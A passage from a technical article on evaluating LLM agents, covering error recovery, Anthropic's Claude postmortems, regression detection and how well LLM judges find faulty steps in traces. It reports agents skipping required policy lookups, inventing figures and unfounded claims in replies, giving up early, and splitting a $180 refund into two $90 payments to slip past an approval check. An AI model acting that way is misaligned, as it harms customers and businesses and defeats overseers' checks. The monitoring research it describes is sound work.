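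Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. The grader checks only the last subtask and the earlier subtasks it depends on, so a chain can pass despite an intermediate failure. Failures also cluster, because a model that can handle the early subtasks in one simulated system can usually handle the later ones. Neither explanation requires the agent to repair a failed step, yet fitting the recovery formula to the two pass rates would give an r of about 66%. To estimate r, a developer has to find failed steps in the log and count how many the agent repaired.

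Clustering of failures raises the success rate for the same average f. Suppose half of the shop's conversations have a step failure rate of 10% and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but without recovery 67.4% of runs succeed, compared with 59.9% when failures are spread evenly. Clustering also weakens the step test. If all ten steps of a run always failed or succeeded together, they would give no more information than one step, and the test would need about 430 runs instead of 44.

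One error can also make the next more likely. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) compared repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After a tool call that departed from the path shared by successful runs, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. A departure isn't necessarily a failure, but successful runs stayed closer to the shared path.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) collects further evidence. GPT-4's file edits in an early coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult files could explain much of that gap. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a stronger test, in which putting wrong earlier outputs into a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

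If errors cause further errors, a rise in the error rate f may also lower the recovery rate r, and success can then fall quickly. If f doubles to 10% and r drops from 95% to 80%, success falls from 97.5% to 81.7%, which a test could detect with about 55 runs. The end-to-end score is therefore least informative early on, while the agent can still repair the extra errors.

The speed of recovery also matters. In a model by Wang and colleagues, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of all runs have not failed after 100 steps. If contaminated runs have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, that share rises to about 60%. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured.

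Counting failed steps wouldn't detect a fall in r alone. If r dropped from 95% to 90% while f stayed at 5%, success would again fall from 97.5% to 95.1%. Measuring r directly wouldn't save many runs, because it would take about 430 failed steps per version, or about 860 runs at half a failed step per run.

Recovery also depends on the kind of fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. Agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Recovery followed a different pattern. Two fault-free runs agreed 63.3% of the time, and only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery below this baseline, to 39.9%. A refund agent whose order tool disappeared could therefore do much worse than one whose tool sometimes timed out, even with the same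 number of failed steps.

### Retries, tokens and delays

Repairing a failed step takes at least one extra step. In the example with 95% recovery, doubling f raises the average number of repaired failures per run from about 0.48 to 0.95. The share of runs with at least one failed step rises from 40% to 65%, but the success rate falls by only 2.4 points.

Total cost is a less sensitive signal than the number of retries. If each repair takes one extra step, the average run grows from about 10.5 to 11 steps, a rise of less than 5%. Token use can grow faster because a failed attempt stays in the conversation and the model rereads it on every later call.

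Users complained about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025, but neither the company's own use nor its top-line product metrics immediately showed a problem, according to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). Average latency had improved. In individual sessions, however, engineers found the agent retrying tasks with longer and longer timeouts. It also sometimes deleted and recreated a file after failing to apply a patch, which could cause trouble if something interrupted it halfway.

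The team found no single large cause. However, a growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary, and performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Step-level changes could also leave final scores unchanged. With an improved patch tool, scores on several evaluations stayed the same, but the model used about 10% fewer tokens. Reversing that change would have raised the token count without affecting those scores.

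Higher costs don't always mean lower quality, since customers may be asking harder questions. Costs can also fall when quality falls. If the refund agent started giving up after one failed search, it would make fewer calls and answer sooner.

### August and September 2025: three infrastructure bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a period in which bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses:

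- From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31.
- From August 25, a faulty configuration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors into code.
- In the same week, new code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause.

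Anthropic writes that its evaluations didn't capture the degradation users reported, in part because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". This is consistent with a high recovery rate r, but the report gives neither that rate nor any evaluation scores, so readers can't tell how much of the degradation went undetected because Claude recovered. Anthropic also blames its reliance on noisy evaluations, privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations, and symptoms that differed between platforms.

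Even without any recovery, the routing error could have gone unnoticed because it affected so few requests. Suppose a system normally succeeds 97.5% of the time and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall success falls to 96.7%, and detecting that drop takes about 7,200 runs per version. Individual users could still have a much worse experience, because once a server of the wrong type had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Comparing success between server types would have taken far fewer runs than comparing overall success, but someone would have had to think of doing it.

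It is uncertain whether step scores would have caught these bugs earlier. Code can easily check for Thai characters in an English answer, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A record of which server handled each request could have revealed the routing error without any judgement of quality. The compiler bug is harder to catch because its effects depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. A step test could therefore have passed on one run and failed on the next. Anthropic plans to use more sensitive evaluations and to run evaluations continuously on production systems, neither of which requires step-level tests.

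### March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another set of complaints to three changes in its coding agent. The changes did not affect the underlying API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the interface appear frozen. Its tests had detected slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, along with much shorter delays, and Anthropic judged the trade-off acceptable. It reversed the change on April 7 after users objected. A monitor that flagged rising cost would have recorded the original change as an improvement.

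On March 26, an update to Claude Code introduced a bug. When a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still edit files and call tools, but it gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

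The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions. A test could trigger it only by leaving a session idle for an hour, whether the evaluator scored steps or outcomes. If a test had included the pause, checking the input to each model call could have shown that the earlier reasoning was missing, even if the agent finished its task.

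By discarding reasoning, the bug also changed the text sent with each request, so the system could no longer reuse cached computation from earlier requests. Anthropic believes this explains separate user complaints that usage limits were running out faster than expected. An increase in cache misses in resumed sessions would have been a useful warning, although it wouldn't have identified the cause. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the bug, and released a fix on April 10.

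On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression, but the tests were too narrow. During the investigation, engineers removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In its report, Anthropic doesn't say whether that evaluation scored steps or outcomes. It reverted the change on April 20.

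InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed step-level data from 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, but that Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all of her claims.

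Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team disputed part of the analysis in *Issue*, a Hacker News discussion. He wrote that a February update hid the model's thinking from the interface but did not change the thinking itself. After such an update, a measure based on visible thinking could change even though the model had not. The order of tool calls is less affected by display changes, but a shift towards earlier edits might also reflect different users or easier tasks.

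### Detecting regressions over time

The figure of 950 runs assumes that the two versions attempt separate samples of tasks. If both attempt the same tasks, a paired test often needs fewer runs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting only the tasks where the versions disagree. Let b be the number of tasks that only the old version passed and c the number that only the new version passed. If neither version is better, each disagreement is equally likely to add to b or c. A b well above c is evidence of a regression.

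Suppose the new refund agent fails 3.2% of all tasks where the old one passed, and passes 0.8% of all tasks where the old one failed. The net drop is again 2.4 points, but a paired test needs only about 535 tasks, each run once with both versions. This smaller number depends on the same tasks failing repeatedly. If failures were random on every run, more tasks would change result in both directions, and the paired test would again need about 950 tasks.

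Kübler and colleagues tested modified versions of language models on up to 25,282 questions and could tell that a drop of about 0.3 percentage points was real. Rerunning an unchanged model altered 1.3% of its results, so a changed answer alone doesn't show damage. They also found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions in one benchmark never changed result over ten noisy runs, and they suggest removing such questions to save money. Removing such tasks from an agent's tests would be a mistake if the evaluator also scores steps, because a refund task that always passes may still contain a growing number of failures that get repaired along the way.

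An average over all tasks can hide a fault that affects only some of them. *CASPER* (2026) therefore selects regression tests by slice, meaning a group of related cases on which the system should perform uniformly. The refund agent's slices might be damaged goods, late returns and conversations that resume after a long pause. A slice for resumed sessions could have exposed the Claude Code bug if the tests reproduced the pause.

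Another approach, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), compares behaviour instead of success to reduce the cost of repeated testing. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-point drop with 90% power takes about 100 runs per scenario. A suite of 50 scenarios would need 5,000 runs, or $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. His method condenses each trace into a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as tool use and output structure, and tests whether the average fingerprint has changed.

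In Bhardwaj's experiments, fingerprints detected changes in behaviour with 86% power, while pass-or-fail tests had zero power because the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout. This shows that fingerprints are sensitive to change, but not whether they can be used to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. The runs were also short, averaging 112 tokens for GPT-5.2, so the method still needs testing on agents that work for dozens of steps.

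These methods compare two known versions. On live traffic, a developer may not know when something changed, or even that it did. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as change-point detection, which looks for a lasting shift in a stream of data. A classic method, CUSUM, keeps a running total. To watch for a rise in the step failure rate from 5% to 10%, a developer could add 0.925 for each failed step and subtract 0.075 for each successful one, never letting the total go below zero:

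```
total = max(0, previous total + failure − 0.075)
```

Here, failure is 1 for a failed step and 0 otherwise. At a 5% failure rate the total tends to drift down, and at 10% it tends to drift up until it crosses an alarm threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays detection. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM to signals from agent traces to catch a failing run before it ends. Detecting a worse version instead requires tracking the signal across many runs.

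If a signal doesn't track quality, the choice of signal matters more than the alarm method. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), two automatic quality measures rose as accuracy fell, because the failing model's replies became more alike while remaining locally coherent. A monitor set to detect a drop in those measures would not have raised an alarm. Part of the decline also came within the first 20 turns, before a detector could establish a baseline. None of the detectors passed the study's tests, so teams should check a signal against known failures before relying on it for alarms.

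A team that has found a fault can use the trace to stop it from returning. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) checks OpenTelemetry traces with assertions while replacing the model's responses with fixed ones. The fixed responses make the tests repeatable but prevent them from detecting that a new model has got worse.

*Chronicle* (2026) reruns selected parts of a recorded failure with new code and takes everything else from the record. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, its tests flagged every unfixed incident and accepted the repaired code. For the refund agent, a developer could replay a run in which the payment tool timed out and check that the new code looks for an existing refund before paying again.

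## How reliably automated judges find the failed step

A step failure rate is only as accurate as the evaluator that labels the steps, and on live traffic that evaluator is often an LLM judge. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer without checking her eligibility. The judge has to flag the run as faulty (detection), identify the step where it went wrong (localisation) and label the type of mistake (classification). It can get one of these right and another wrong, for instance by flagging the run but marking the identity check as the faulty step, so each needs its own score.

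### Faults planted in correct runs

An evaluator needs runs with known faults to measure how well a judge detects them. Mohammadi produced these with his simulated support desk. A fixed script plays the agent and always follows the refund procedure, so every unedited run is correct. To make each faulty run, he copied a correct one, changed one step and executed the tool calls again, so all later results still came from the simulated desk. The final set of 400 runs had 100 clean runs and 50 for each of six types of fault.

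The correct run behind each faulty one is its clean parent. Mohammadi measures how much the fault itself changes a judge's verdicts, which he calls paired discrimination:

```
paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged
                        − share of their clean parents flagged
```

If a judge flags 40 of 50 faulty refunds, its recall is 80%. If it also flags 38 of the 50 clean runs they were made from, or 76%, its paired discrimination is the difference between the two rates, only 0.04, because it would have raised nearly all of those flags without the fault. Paired discrimination is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags don't depend on the fault.

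Mohammadi used an open 14-billion-parameter model, qwen2.5:14b, as both a reply judge and a step judge. The reply judge was given only the request and the final reply, and decided whether the reply resolved the case. The step judge was given every thought, tool call and result, and checked each step against the procedure. The figures for telling faulty runs from clean ones cover the 251 faulty runs that were each derived from one of the 100 clean runs.

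| Fault | Reply judge: recall | Reply judge: discrimination | Step judge: recall | Step judge: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Skips the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds more than the check allowed | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
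| Stops before acting | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

The first four faults leave the reply unchanged from the clean parent. The reply judge therefore saw the same input for both runs in each pair, and it gave the same verdict on all 151 such pairs. Its recall of 34% to 76% came entirely from flagging replies that it also flagged in the clean runs. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs where the agent rightly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer case. Its recall was high on skipped checks and excessive refunds because they could occur only in cases that ended in a refund, which it tended to flag. Its recall was lower on the other two faults, which were spread over all cases.

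In October, Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model. Recall on these four faults fell to 20–26%, and discrimination stayed at zero.

Reporting recall separately for silent and loud faults can still mislead. The reply judge's paired discrimination was 0.39 on loud faults and 0.05 on silent ones, but it flagged 84% of loud faults and 45% of silent ones, so a team that saw only recall might conclude that it catches most of the serious errors.

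### What the step judge needed, and what it missed

The step judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. It differed from the reply judge in both its input and its instructions, so Mohammadi also tested the two remaining combinations. Telling the model to check every step was useless when it received only the reply. When it received every step but was told to judge only the reply, its discrimination on these faults was 0.69. It caught all 100 refunds that skipped the check or exceeded the allowed amount, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. Developers who give a judge the full trace should therefore also tell it to check the steps.

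Even then, the judge rarely compared the reply with the evidence. In one run, the agent followed the procedure and then told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", though no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge reviewed all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. Mohammadi tested four invented sentences. The judge caught the one that promised a voucher in all eight runs, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. Checking each claim in the reply separately might work better, but he didn't test this.

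Whenever the step judge detected a fault in an action the agent had taken, it named the right step (209 of 209). Its answers are harder to score when the agent stops too early, because the fault is an action that never happened. Mohammadi labelled the last step the agent took as the failed step, so a judge that named the missing action, such as a payment, was counted as wrong.

Classification was much less reliable. The judge gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected. It caught all 50 invented product codes but classified 35 of them as a wrong choice of tool. That label is defensible, since a policy request for a product that doesn't exist serves no purpose, but a dashboard that counted errors by type would be misleading.

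A smaller model, llama3.1:8b, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones, so its discrimination was about zero. Its recall was 99%, and its F1 score of 0.85 looks respectable only because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. It still identified the right step in 222 of its 297 correct detections, so a good localisation score doesn't establish that a judge can tell a faulty run from a sound one.

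Taking a majority vote over three verdicts from the 14-billion-parameter model didn't measurably help either. It raised the time per run from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds, and for most of the invented promises that it missed, none of the three verdicts had flagged the run. (The reply judge took 3.5 seconds.)

### How many alarms would be right

Three in four of Mohammadi's runs were faulty, a far higher share than a shop would hope to see. If p is the share of runs with a fault, the share of flags that are right is:

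```
precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)
```

Suppose 50 of the shop's next 1,000 refund runs contain a fault, or 5%:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply judge | 31 of 50 | 314 of 950 | 9% |
| Step judge, no false alarms | 43 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 100% |
| Step judge, 3.6% false alarms | 43 of 50 | 34 of 950 | about 55% |
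| 8-billion-parameter judge | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 5% |

The step judge has two rows because it raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, which are too few to establish that its false-alarm rate is zero. The upper end of the 95% interval is 3.6%, and at that rate nearly half of its flags would be wrong. A team that wants to use a judge as a gate therefore needs to test it on many more clean runs than faulty ones.

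Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion with a monitor that compares the agent model's internal activations with those from successful runs. If its threshold is set to flag 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alarms would be right if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% would be right if 1% failed. They recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people read first. They also tested a 24-billion-parameter LLM judge on τ-bench runs, and it labeled 99% of them as failures.

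Mohammadi's judges may also do worse on faults that an agent makes on its own. He had qwen2.5:14b act as the agent in 60 runs, and his rule checker found faults in 13, all of them early stops. The step judge caught six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. The seven it missed ended in a reply that read like a resolution, whereas the planted ones always ended in a promise to get back to the customer. Thirteen runs is a small sample, and the same model acted as agent and judge, but the gap is a reason to doubt that results on planted faults also hold for faults that agents make on their own.

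### The same test with a frontier model

Results from two small models can't establish what the best judges can do. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to Sauron, a judge running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They planted 13 kinds of fault in the work of a personal assistant and matched each of 637 faulty runs with a clean one. Sauron uses one model to search the trace and the final state of the environment for evidence, rather than reading the whole trace at once. A separate check compares each of the model's claims with the original record before the claim can support a verdict.

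Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones, a discrimination of 0.95. At a 5% fault rate, about 72% of its flags would be right. Other judges did much worse with the same model:

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| Autorubric, final response only | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| Autorubric, with the full trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
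| Agent-as-a-Judge, with access to the trace | 78% | 42% | $0.07 |

A stronger model therefore didn't make up for seeing only the response, and access to the trace helped some judges far more than others. The largest gaps came from runs where the agent's claims contradicted the environment. For example, a judge would have to check the shop's records to discover that the refund agent had reported a payment they didn't contain. On such mismatches, Autorubric with the full trace flagged clean runs far more often than faulty ones (a discrimination of −0.94), while Sauron's discrimination was 0.90.

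On a mixed set of 860 criteria, removing Sauron's access to the trace lowered its F1 score by 0.15. Removing the separate check of claims lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%, so a team on a tight budget could reasonably skip that check. However, the faults are synthetic, and all the runs came from one agent model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### Locating errors in real traces

Two datasets from 2025 test how well judges locate errors that agents made themselves. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled 148 OpenTelemetry traces from web research (GAIA) and software repair (SWE-bench). They found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace, and recorded the category of each error and the span where it occurred. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified both correctly for 11% of the errors.

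The other dataset is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Its labels mark the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A masked fault can't be decisive under this definition because its run succeeded. Who&When can therefore test how well a judge explains a failure, but not whether it would find a fault in a successful run. TRAIL suits that question better because it labels every error and includes successful runs.

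Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o find the decisive error in three ways. It could read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. They also tried a hybrid, which read the whole log to pick the agent at fault and then examined only that agent's steps. On the logs from one hand-built system, the results were:

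| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 57.0% | 4.4% | 17,106 |
| One step at a time | 36.0% | 7.9% | 87,720 |
| Repeated halving | 44.0% | 6.9% | 34,659 |
| Hybrid | 57.0% | 12.3% | 149,177 |

A random guess would name the right step about 4% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time on average, and a different method was best for identifying the step, at 14.2%. Reading the whole log gives the judge the context to see which agent misled the others, but makes it hard to pick out one step among dozens. Given the whole log, GPT-4o came within five steps of the error 43% of the time.

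Scores have risen since then. Naagarajan and Streif list the best published step accuracies as 52% on Who&When's automatically generated systems and 28% on the hand-built one. They compare these with rules that don't read the log. Always naming the first step would be right 16% of the time on the generated systems, and always naming the last step would be right 12% of the time on the hand-built one.

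### Splitting the trace or the question

Much of the progress on TRAIL has come from giving a judge less to do at once. In *What is Your Agent’s GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the work among specialised judges, called Agent GPA. One checks whether each step follows from the earlier context, another looks for wasted steps, and others assess the plan, the choice of tools and the individual tool calls. Jia and colleagues also removed the repeated copies of the conversation found in many traces. On 59 GAIA traces with 281 known errors, their judges identified 95% of the errors and located 86%, while TRAIL's own judge identified 55% and located 49%. The difference was largest for low-impact errors, where the specialised judges caught 81% and TRAIL's judge caught 23%.

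These figures have two weaknesses. Jia and colleagues refined their prompts on the other half of the GAIA traces, so the judges had instructions and examples suited to this agent. They also had people check whether a judge had found each known error, which measures recall but not how many sound steps the judges flagged.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) splits the trace into spans, each a single model call or tool call. Their company, Deepchecks, sells evaluation software. GPT-5.4 scores each span separately, then judges the agent's overall behaviour. The two kinds of check catch different errors. In one trace, the agent had to find airflow figures in a YouTube video and ended up inventing them. Both checks caught the invented figures, but only the span checks found a malformed tool call, and only the overall check found that the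 searches had returned nothing relevant.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on TRAIL too. The studies use "location accuracy" for different quantities, so their numbers can't be ranked against one another:

| Judge | What the location score counts | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent GPA, Claude Sonnet 4 | Known errors that the judge located | 86% | not tested |
| Deepchecks, GPT-5.4 | Flagged spans that contain a known error | 82% | 86% |
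| GPT-5.4, whole trace in one pass | Flagged spans that contain a known error | 29% | 7% |
| Sauron, GPT-5.6 Sol | Known error spans that the judge found | 73% | 43% |
| TRAIL's judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | Known error spans that the judge found | 55% | 21% |

If a judge flags two of a trace's five faulty spans and nothing else, it scores 100% on the Deepchecks measure and 40% on Sauron's. A developer needs both figures to estimate how often steps fail.

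The comparison within each study is fair, and the split version did much better with the same model. Naming the category as well as the span is still difficult. Sauron got both right for 44% of the labelled pairs on GAIA and 10% on SWE-bench. It cost about $5.70 per trace, compared with $2.70 for TRAIL's judge. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, Sauron cost about $1.40 per trace and still beat TRAIL's judge running on the more expensive model.

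### Long traces

Some traces don't fit into a model's input. Madvil and colleagues had to exclude 23% of the SWE-bench traces when GPT-5.4 read each one in a single pass. Even when logs fit, accuracy falls as they get longer. In Who&When's longest logs, which have 93 to 130 steps, the three basic methods almost never named the right step.

A judge that reads one step at a time still has this problem if it stops at the first step it flags. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has an 8% chance of reaching an error at step 50 without stopping too early (0.95⁴⁹). This may be why that method's accuracy fell especially sharply with length. A judge that scores every span doesn't stop early, but at the same 5% rate it would still wrongly flag about five spans in a sound run of 100 steps.

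*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an error may also surface long after the agent made it. If the refund agent looks up a stranger's order at the start, the lookup returns a valid order, and the policy search and eligibility check then work normally. The first visible sign may be a payment to the wrong person. To see the mistake at the lookup step, a judge needs the customer's original message as well as the lookup itself.

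### When there is no single failed step

When a model requests a refund with a malformed order number, the trace records one span for the model call and another for the failed tool call, and either could count as the failed step. Madvil and colleagues found a TRAIL trace that repeated the same malformed call, and the annotators had marked the tool span as the error in two steps and the model span in the next two. A judge that consistently marked the model span would lose points because the labels are inconsistent.

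Naagarajan and Streif found more than one faulty span in 81% of the 143 TRAIL traces they examined. A judge that names only one step in such a trace leaves out the others.

Some failures have no wrong action to find. In many of the τ-bench failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, the agent gave up and handed the customer to a colleague while the task was still possible. They replayed 596 failed runs and found that only 66 (11%) contained a database change that had put the goal out of reach. In the rest, they labeled the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step. As a result, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs, more often than any method they tested.

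The judges did poorly partly because they hadn't been given this convention. When Naagarajan and Streif instructed one judge to count the give-up point as the failed step, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. The share of failures with a verifiable wrong action also varies greatly, reaching 87% for GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, so localisation scores from different agents may not measure the same skill.

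Experts also disagree about which steps cause a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the steps they thought had caused each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three agreed on 16%, and 56% had only one vote. Some disagreements were about strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. The researchers argue that benchmarks with a single correct step make judges look worse than they are. Their own scoring rewards a judge for ranking steps in the same order as the experts' votes. Under this scoring, five of the six models did well above a random ranking on both sets of logs. The sixth, o3-mini, did so only on the logs from the hand-built system.

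Newer benchmarks deal with the ambiguity in different ways. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures made by planting an error in a successful run and keeping only the cases where it changed the result. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but this method excludes silent faults. According to *DeFA* (2026), some of the benchmark's runs have several accepted answers. The test set in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) keeps only errors with clear boundaries and evidence inside the log, so judges may score higher on it than on ordinary logs.

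Developers can also reduce the ambiguity by writing precise criteria. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed 65 cases in which Sauron disagreed with human labels, and in all but three the dispute was about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. For the refund agent, "no payment before a successful eligibility check on the same order" is less ambiguous than "the agent followed the policy".

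If several steps could still be the cause, a ranked list of them is more useful to a developer than a single answer. Combining one answer from each of three different models gave In and colleagues better rankings than combining three answers from any single model, because answers from different models differed more than repeated answers from the same model.

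## Weighing step scores against outcome scores

Suppose the refund agent pays the right customer the correct $60 but skips the eligibility check. An outcome score counts this run as a success. The argument for counting the skipped check against it has four premises:

1. The test cases don't cover every case the agent will meet in use.
2. A fault that did no harm in a tested case can do harm in another.
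3. Step scores detect such faults.
4. Acting on step scores improves the agent.

Together, these premises imply that a developer who looks only at outcomes will release faults that step scores would have exposed. Each premise is open to an objection, and the replies are more convincing for some faults than for others.

### Do the premises hold?

Developers who prefer outcome scores can fill a gap in coverage by adding test cases, such as the customer whose headphones arrived 40 days ago, but they can only add cases they have thought of. Ten yes-or-no facts about an order, such as whether it was a gift or carries a restocking fee, give 1,024 combinations, while a rule such as "check eligibility before paying" covers all of them.

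Step checks also have a coverage gap, because they can test a rule only if the run reaches the action it governs. In *PROBE* (2026), an auditor model posed as a customer and repeatedly asked an airline agent to book for eight passengers. The agent never called the booking tool, so the check on the passenger limit never ran, and a count of zero violations would not show that the agent follows that rule.

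*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who wants to cancel a flight and says she booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. In several runs, the agent cancelled the flight without looking up the booking date, so the result was correct only if she had told the truth. Across six models, agents skipped a lookup that the policy required in 8% to 17% of successful runs that changed the database.

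Other faults would never do harm. If the agent writes "Let me check" in the same message as a lookup, no customer loses money. A developer can sort faults by trying to describe a customer for whom the fault would change the result. For the skipped eligibility check, that is any customer who doesn't qualify for a refund. If the agent skips the check in 20% of 1,000 refund requests, and 3% of those customers don't qualify, the shop pays six refunds it doesn't owe, or $360 at $60 each. The 3% may also rise if people learn that the agent doesn't always check and ask for refunds they aren't owed.

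How well step scores detect these faults depends on the rules as well as the judge, whose errors can outnumber rare faults. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into code that blocks forbidden tool calls, and tests the code by replaying recorded runs. One of its rules, which required the customer's confirmation before a booking, would have blocked five of the six booking calls in runs that passed the benchmark. Some of those five may have been real violations, since a passing run can contain a forbidden call, but someone should review a rule with that record before using it.

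*PolicyGuard* (2026) reports a clearer mistake by its checker, which reviews an agent's proposed actions. The checker required the agent to formally offer travel insurance again after the customer had declined it. The agent passed all four attempts at this task without the checker but only two of four with it.

Rabinovich and colleagues avoid one cause of false alarms by accepting any lookup that supplies the required fact. Their program runs the code that guards a tool, records what information the code fetches, and searches earlier in the run for the same lookup or an equivalent one. They tested it on about 400 runs that one of them labelled by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors, but code written by GPT-5.1-Codex often missed lookups that were in the log.

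*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check but still break the policy as a whole. For example, if the refund agent needs a manager's approval for anything above $100, it could settle a $180 claim with two payments of $90. Both payments would pass a step check, and only adding them up across the thread would reveal the problem.

There is evidence for and against the last premise, that acting on step scores improves the agent. *PolicyGuide* (2026) guides an agent through a whole workflow instead of reviewing one action at a time. On 40 held-out shop tasks, 34.7% of the database changes in its passing runs lacked a required lookup, compared with 47.3% for PolicyGuard. PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard had about the same number of passing runs (120 and 117), so the improvement didn't worsen outcomes.

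Interrupting an agent during a run is riskier. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a critic model interrupted a small model, Qwen3-8B, when it predicted that the run would fail. In one set of runs on HotPotQA, the interruptions rescued 7 failing runs but spoiled 11 that would have succeeded. One question asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Without the critic, the agent immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo". With the critic, three alarms led the agent to reconsider and answer in Chinese characters, which the test marked as wrong.

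*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging alarms by their consequences, such as how often retrying after an alarm turns a failing run into a success. Comparisons between actions should allow each the same number of attempts, because a retry may succeed by chance. Using step scores to improve the agent between releases is safer than using them to interrupt it, since the developer can rerun the outcome tests before customers use the new version.

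### Why Anthropic and Google favour outcomes

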